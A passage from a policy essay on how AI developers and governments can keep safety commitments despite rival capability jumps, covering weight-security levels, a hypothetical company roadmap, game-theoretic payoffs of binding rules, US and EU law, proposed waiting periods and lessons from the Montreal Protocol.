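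At SL4, a company isolates the computers that store the weights and puts four independent layers of security around them. It also uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the only outgoing connection carries 100 kilobytes a second. A thief who controlled every computer inside would need 2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or 231 days, to send the weights out. But the same connection could serve only about 500 customers at once, if each received 50 tokens of text a second at four bytes a token. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to ordinary work.

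RAND gives no timetable for SL4, but warns that it may require changes to how data centres are set up and that some of the strongest measures could take years. It usually advises companies to complete one level before investing in the next. But a company that must climb several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest measures alongside the easier ones.

The Task Force follows that advice in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which concentrates on measures that a company can't add at short notice. Chipmakers need years to develop security features, so a company has to ask for them while a chip is still being designed. Secure buildings and a system for vetting staff also take a long time to set up. The draft standard would keep the most sensitive weights within a single building and have staff carry large transfers on encrypted disks. This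 might rule out training one model across several sites, so a company that spreads its data centres across a country today may be making SL5 much harder to reach.

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. They don't ask companies to adopt it now. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once AI can automate research, but won't commit to it alone. Committing only to prepare for SL4 would be a much smaller promise, which Anthropic could make without waiting for its rivals.

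### A roadmap in four parts

Alder's roadmap could treat safeguards differently depending on how long they take to build and whether Birch's progress affects their value. In this example, which uses invented figures, Alder reviews every part of the roadmap each quarter and again within a week of a confirmed capability jump.

| Part | Evidence reviewed | Decision | Reserve | If a rival's jump comes halfway |
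|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful whatever rivals do, such as monitoring Alder's own agents | Incidents, missed alerts and the share of work covered | Which work to cover next | 3% of computing power | Cover the riskiest work at once and the rest within a month |
| Slow to build, such as secure buildings | Suppliers' delivery dates, the effect on productivity and how soon a state might want the model | Pay for the next step, wait or stop | The full cost of the next step | Pay for all the remaining slow steps |
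| Ready to expand, such as a small secure data centre | Results of a surprise drill every six months | Enlarge it or fix what failed | 5% of computing power and an emergency fund | Move the new model in within a week |
| Uncertain, such as a new kind of filter | Whether the prototype passed a test set in advance | Continue, change or drop it | The cost of one more prototype | Finish the current test, then move the staff if it fails |

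The first part should have fixed dates, since a rival's release gives Alder no reason to postpone monitoring its own agents. The computing power reserved for this part is a rough estimate. OpenAI's monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. If Alder's internal models use 30% of its computing power and it monitors half of that work, monitoring the other half would take another 3% of Alder's total (0.2 × 15%).

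Slow measures need money set aside for the next step, because a competitor's jump may come just when Alder's directors most want to spend on catching up. Alder should also use each step to answer a question about the next. Anthropic used its prototype to find out how much extreme security would slow its staff down, which is much cheaper to learn before constructing a building.

An idle reserve is expensive, and managers will want to use it. Alder could sell the spare 5% of its computing power cheaply to customers who accept that Alder may interrupt their work. Using the reserve for safety research would be worse, because an emergency would stop that research when Alder needed it most.

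Alder should also practise pausing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz worries that Anthropic's new policy no longer ensures the company remains physically able to pause. A drill would show which training runs can stop without losing work, which customers need warning and how long Alder could go without new revenue.

Alder should drop an uncertain goal when a test shows that the idea doesn't work, and people outside the project should make that judgment. Alder should then publish the reason and keep the money within the same area of safety. If Anthropic had followed that last rule in October, it would have replaced its alignment goal when retiring it.

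### A jump that comes a year early

Suppose Alder now has SL2 and expects to need SL4 in three years. Reaching SL3 will take a year. The slow parts of SL4, such as the building and special hardware, will take 18 months, and moving everything in and switching it on will take another six months. If Alder does these one after another, it will finish exactly on time.

Birch's jump comes after two years instead, and Alder soon has a model just as strong. Alder is a year into the slow work and needs six more months to finish it, then another six to switch over, so it goes 12 months without SL4. If a plan has no slack, each month that the danger comes early adds a month without the needed security.

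If Alder had started the slow work at the beginning, alongside SL3, it would have finished after 18 months and needed only the six months to switch over when the jump came. If it had waited for evidence of a jump before starting the slow work, it would have needed 24 months.

Even six months is a long time to leave a model exposed, so Alder should also have a small secure site. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes pilot sites that could serve as "emergency" sites for models whose importance becomes clear only after training. Alder could move its new model to such a site within a week, but it would then have only 5% of its usual computing power for that model and would have to do the rest of its work with older ones.

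The pilot sites that IFP describes can run a finished model but not train its successor, so the roadmap has to specify what happens to Alder's next training run during those six months. Alder could wait, or train with weaker protection while Birch moves ahead. Alder should decide this before the jump, because afterwards it will weigh every argument for waiting against its fear of losing customers.

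Starting early could waste money. If the slow work costs 30, the pilot site 10 and the final switch 60, Alder will have spent 40 by the time it can decide whether it needs SL4. If it doesn't, most of that 40 is lost, though that is better than losing 100. Birch's release might reduce the need for SL4, because a state that can easily steal an equally good model from Birch gains less by stealing Alder's. But Alder would still have to protect its model from sabotage and prevent the theft of its next one, so Birch's poor security is a weak reason to cancel the project.

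### Are non-binding goals only publicity?

Anthropic chooses its own goals, grades its own results and can change the roadmap whenever it likes. Mowshowitz calls the policy behind it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Some of the goals are also very easy to meet. Under the goal on the pace of AI development, Anthropic will either publish a framework by 15 January 2027 or explain why it hasn't, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) also reported.

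The objection is correct about the lack of consequences, but the roadmap still has some value. Anthropic published both the original goal and an honest account of the result, so readers can discover that it skipped the physical security. Its policy also requires risk reports to discuss missed goals and changes to the roadmap. A company interested only in publicity would have little reason to keep such records.

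It is less clear that the roadmap makes Anthropic do anything it wouldn't have done anyway. The company's own example of a successful forcing function is ASL-3. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for the ASL-3 safeguards, including four layers of protection against misuse, and it activated them seven months later. But the old policy would have held a model back until the safeguards were ready, and nothing in the current roadmap requires Anthropic to delay a model when a goal is late.

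Making every release depend on the roadmap would again create promises that become ruinous after a rival's sudden advance. As a more durable alternative, Williams and Freund suggest committing a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the goals. Birch can make Alder's filter late or less useful, but it can't easily stop Alder from keeping 40 engineers on security. Evaluators inside the company could count them and check that Alder hadn't just given product engineers a new title.

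Alder could then change the dates and methods as it learned more, as the Human Genome Project did, while continuing the effort. Anthropic could begin by promising a team and a budget for the physical security it left out of its prototype.

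## What can governments fix that a single company cannot?

A company that keeps a demanding promise alone can lose its lead to a rival that has promised nothing. Governments can remove much of that disadvantage by binding every rival to the same rule. Anthropic attributed its February rewrite to a "collective action problem", because the overall danger depends on what several developers do.

### How a common rule changes the choice

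Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each decide whether to keep a promise to hold back a model until its safeguards work. The invented payoffs below combine each company's profits with its share of the danger, with Alder's payoff listed first.

| What they do | No rule | Fine of 5 for either company | Fine of 5 for Alder only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their promises | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
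| Only Alder keeps its promise | 1, 8 | 1, 3 | 1, 8 |
| Only Birch keeps its promise | 8, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both drop their promises | 3, 3 | −2, −2 | −2, 3 |
| Likely result | Both drop | Both keep | Only Alder keeps |

Without a rule, Alder does better by dropping its promise whatever Birch does, since it gets 8 instead of 6 if Birch keeps its promise and 3 instead of 1 if Birch drops it. Birch faces the same choice, so both drop their promises and get 3, although both would prefer the 6 they would get by keeping them. Fining either company 5 for dropping its promise makes keeping it the better choice, as would any fine above 2.

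If the fine applies only to Alder, perhaps because Birch is in another country, Alder keeps its promise and gets 1, which is less than the 3 it would get with no law.

The fine also has to be likely. If a government catches only 30% of breaches, a fine of 5 costs a company 1.5 on average, which is less than the 2 it gains by cheating. For a fine of 5 to deter cheating, the government must catch more than 40% of breaches. A capability jump can make even a well-enforced fine too small. If the payoff for being the only company to break its promise rises from 8 to 13, the fine must be above 7, even if the government catches every breach.

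### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). If Alder ignores its published promise, it can therefore break the law as well as damage its reputation.

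But Alder may rewrite the promise. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no minimum level of safety and doesn't list acceptable reasons, so Alder could cite Birch's release. It could loosen its rule on the day of that release and publish its justification 30 days later, when rivals would typically be more than halfway to the next capability record.

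A company can also leave its most ambitious promises out of the document it writes to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) said when it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices beyond legal requirements. Breaking one of those extra promises might not violate SB 53's rule on frameworks, although the act also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

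California's fines are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The computing threshold may also leave gaps. Most of 2026's Claude models fall below it on Kaplan's figures, so some may not count as frontier models, depending on how California counts operations. Anthropic would then not need a transparency report for those models, though it could still need a framework if it has trained a larger model.

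New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. Lawmakers rewrote the act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster reports that they also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. As in California, a developer will apparently be able to weaken its framework if it publishes the change.

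New York differs in giving its financial regulator broad power to write further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The regulator might be able to require notice before a company loosens its framework, which would give outsiders time to object.

The EU is stricter because its AI Act sets a duty that a company can't rewrite. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, with no exception for what rivals have released. The code of practice fills in the details for companies that sign it. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but must keep their frameworks at least up to the state of the art. They must also record how and why they made each change and give the Commission's AI Office the full updated framework within five business days.

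A signatory can therefore change its framework after a rival's release, but the Commission can judge whether the new version is good enough. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, that would be about $1.4 billion if its revenue stayed at its second-quarter pace for a year.

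The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it in 2025 but still has to comply with the Act. It is unclear how far the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. California's law explicitly requires frameworks to cover internal use, but it can't be used to order a company to stop.

### What leaders proposed in autumn 2026

Amodei's November essay has the most detailed proposal. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its principles:

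- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and the government can block releases, internal use and training.
- Outside evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
- Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
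- The law limits how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. The wait would suit an industry prone to surprises because it would delay every company equally, and a rival's release wouldn't make it obsolete. But it would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

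Lifland estimates that a wait of this length would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland also assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, so the real effect could be smaller.

Amodei would limit the overall pace by having an agency block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this power, combined with the power to block training, as close to a licence to train. Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power used for AI research. An agency could enforce that cap without judging whether a model is safe, and Lifland thinks disputes over such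 judgments are unavoidable given today's science of risk assessment. A cap would therefore be harder to dispute after a competitor's release, but it wouldn't stop companies from finding more efficient methods.

Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. This would keep a weak federal rule from cancelling stronger state ones. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

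In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry set its own pace, pointing out that Anthropic was in the lead when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A rule that slows every company equally tends to keep the leader in front. This is a good reason to have a public agency set the limits rather than to reject them, since the leader would also give up the most by slowing down alone.

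On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but each increase would require proof of adequate safeguards. According to Constantin, OpenAI argues that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord has four layers: controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The auditor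 would assess whether a company's controls work. But each company chooses those controls, so it could loosen them after a rival's release and still pass its audit.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in November, the US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement included this agreement.

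Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, the group of large economies it will chair in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

| Proposal | Number | Enforcer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | A wait of 60 to 90 days | A government agency, not yet chosen | None |
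| Altman and Brockman's limits | None | None | None |
| White House Accord | Four layers of control, but no limit on capabilities | Each company's own board | Signed 29 September 2026, with no deadline |
| US-China talks | None | None | None |
| Manchester Compact | None | None | Britain's 2027 presidency |

Only Amodei's proposal specifies both a number and a type of enforcer, and it requires legislation. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects Trump to veto any AI regulation they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

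### Rules that can change in time

Laws can become outdated just as company promises can, and they usually take longer to correct. Lawmakers can let an agency adjust particular numbers, as the AI Act already lets the European Commission adjust its computing threshold. In California, the Department of Technology will review the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. But the department can only recommend changes to the legislature, which decides whether to pass them.

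Yearly reviews alone are too infrequent, because developers now set about seven capability records a year. The EU's code is better because it requires each signatory to reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. A regulator could similarly hold an extra review whenever independent testers confirm a capability jump.

Emergency powers work faster but are easier to abuse. The US government's order against Anthropic in June, for example, left out rivals that may have had equally capable models. A fairer power would apply to every model that reached the same level in the same tests. It would also require the government to publish its reasons, and would expire after a month or two unless the government went through a fuller procedure.

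Governments could design such a power specifically for sudden advances. After a confirmed advance, a regulator might impose a 30-day ban on any developer loosening its safeguards. Alder could then check whether Birch's model was dangerous without worrying that a third company would weaken its safeguards in the meantime.

### What the Montreal Protocol did

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its negotiators faced the same problem as Alder and Birch. A country that gave up CFCs on its own would lose business to other countries, and the ozone layer would still be damaged.

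The Montreal Protocol could take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven countries had ratified it and those countries accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. If countries met these conditions later, it would take effect 90 days after they did. This protected the first countries to join from being bound alone.

The payoffs for Alder and Birch show why this helps. Suppose Alder signs a promise, backed by the fine of 5, that binds it only if Birch signs too. Alder gets 6 instead of 3 if Birch signs, and still gets 3 if Birch refuses, because neither company is then bound. Signing therefore cannot leave Alder worse off, whereas an unconditional promise could leave it with 1.

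The threshold is harder to choose when more companies are involved. Suppose five developers hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the computing power used for frontier AI. If an agreement needs companies with two-thirds of that computing power, no single company can block it, because the others have at least 70%. But the largest company could then stay outside and race. A 75% threshold would prevent that, but would give the largest company a veto. The Montreal negotiators used trade terms to discourage staying outside.

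Members of the Montreal Protocol had to ban imports of the listed ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later banned imports of some products that contained them. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these terms made joining the better choice once enough others had joined. South Korea, a large exporter of electrical goods, joined in 1992, reportedly in part because it feared losing markets. Every country eventually ratified the protocol.

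Members could also tighten the limits quickly. They agreed to have experts review the science at least every four years. After a review, they could "adjust" the limits on chemicals already on the list by consensus or, if that failed, by a two-thirds vote that met further conditions. Six months after formal notice, an adjustment normally bound every member, including any that had voted against it. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

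In June 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol adjusted its limits on CFCs and adopted an amendment covering more chemicals. The adjustment took effect in about eight months and the amendment in about 25. The original treaty would have halved CFC use by the end of the century. The 1990 adjustment required developed countries to end it by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the date to 1996.

An AI treaty could divide its terms the same way. Members could vote to adjust a computing threshold or the length of a waiting period, while extending the treaty to a new training method would need fresh consent. However, the procedure would have to be much faster, because developers can set four or five new records in eight months.

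Chips are the obvious equivalent of the trade terms, since the most advanced ones come from a few companies in the United States and allied countries. But Amodei wants strong controls on exports of chips to China alongside any cooperation. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to join. Offering to relax them would give China a reason, but the chips could also help a country catch up if it later cheated. Members could release the chips in stages, sending each shipment only after another period of verified compliance.

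The Montreal Protocol is better evidence about how to design an agreement than about how likely governments are to reach one on AI. Manufacturers were already developing substitutes for CFCs, so countries could phase out the chemicals without giving up refrigeration. An AI developer that delays its best model has no equivalent product to sell. Poorer countries also received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to help them switch.

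### Whether rivals may agree, and who would check

Companies can't always create a common rule, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. An agreement to delay products could look like an agreement to limit supply. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that a group can't justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

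Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls. AI developers could similarly agree that none of them would adopt an expensive safeguard before the others.

A statute avoids most of the antitrust risk, because a company that obeys a legal requirement isn't making a deal with its rivals. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can also sponsor voluntary agreements on national defence, and companies that follow them have a defence against antitrust suits. Signing an accord at the White House doesn't provide that protection by itself.

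Checking compliance is easier within one country, where a government can require every developer to admit embedded evaluators. Alder then no longer has to rely on Birch's own claims that it is complying. Amodei compares these evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has also moved towards public enforcement. In June, it proposed that developers answer to an agency "with the authority to act on the results" of their tests (Anthropic, 2026).

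Another country may refuse to admit inspectors. Hidden breaches were a problem even for the Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that can be detected in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Monitoring took about six years to expose the breach, which would be far too late for AI. Governments may be able to count chips, because large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity. They would find it much harder to learn which new training methods a rival was using.

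### Should a country slow down first?

Amodei argues for acting at home because American companies have the best models. The most dangerous abilities will therefore probably appear first where American law already applies. The United States could give up part of its lead to work on safety, while using chip controls, better security and limits on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to keep China from catching up. If Chinese developers rely heavily on copying American models, slowing American development would slow theirs too.

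Lifland replies that this can't gain enough time, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei's own figures support part of this objection. He puts the lead at 6 to 12 months or less, which is usually shorter than the extra year or two he hopes for. Unless the controls lengthen the lead considerably, the United States could gain that time only by letting China pass it or persuading China to slow down too.

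This is why Lifland would pause before negotiating, partly to show China that the United States was serious. A pause that required a real sacrifice would be more convincing than a speech. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's call in June for something like arms control for AI. The weakness of Lifland's plan is that China could use the pause to catch up, and would then have less reason to make concessions.

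Opponents of binding rules argue from that danger. A national law puts domestic companies in Alder's position in the table's last column, and a legislature may need months to change it after a foreign breakthrough. The law would also most burden the companies that report honestly. If an authoritarian government gained the strongest AI as a result, improving the law later could not undo the loss.

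That is a serious argument against a long halt by one country with no way to end it. It is a weak argument against incident reports and outside evaluators, which take some staff time but hardly slow research. A waiting period falls between the two. On Lifland's estimate, a two-month delay to the full automation of AI research would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead, which the United States can probably accept. He expects a longer delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work, and that could use up more than four-fifths of a six-month lead. The agency should therefore be able to shorten the wait as well as lengthen it, although Amodei describes only the discretion to lengthen it.

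The United States can start on the less demanding measures before deciding how long a slowdown has to be. It would also need these measures for any treaty, since it can't offer China inspections of laboratories that its own officials have no right to enter.
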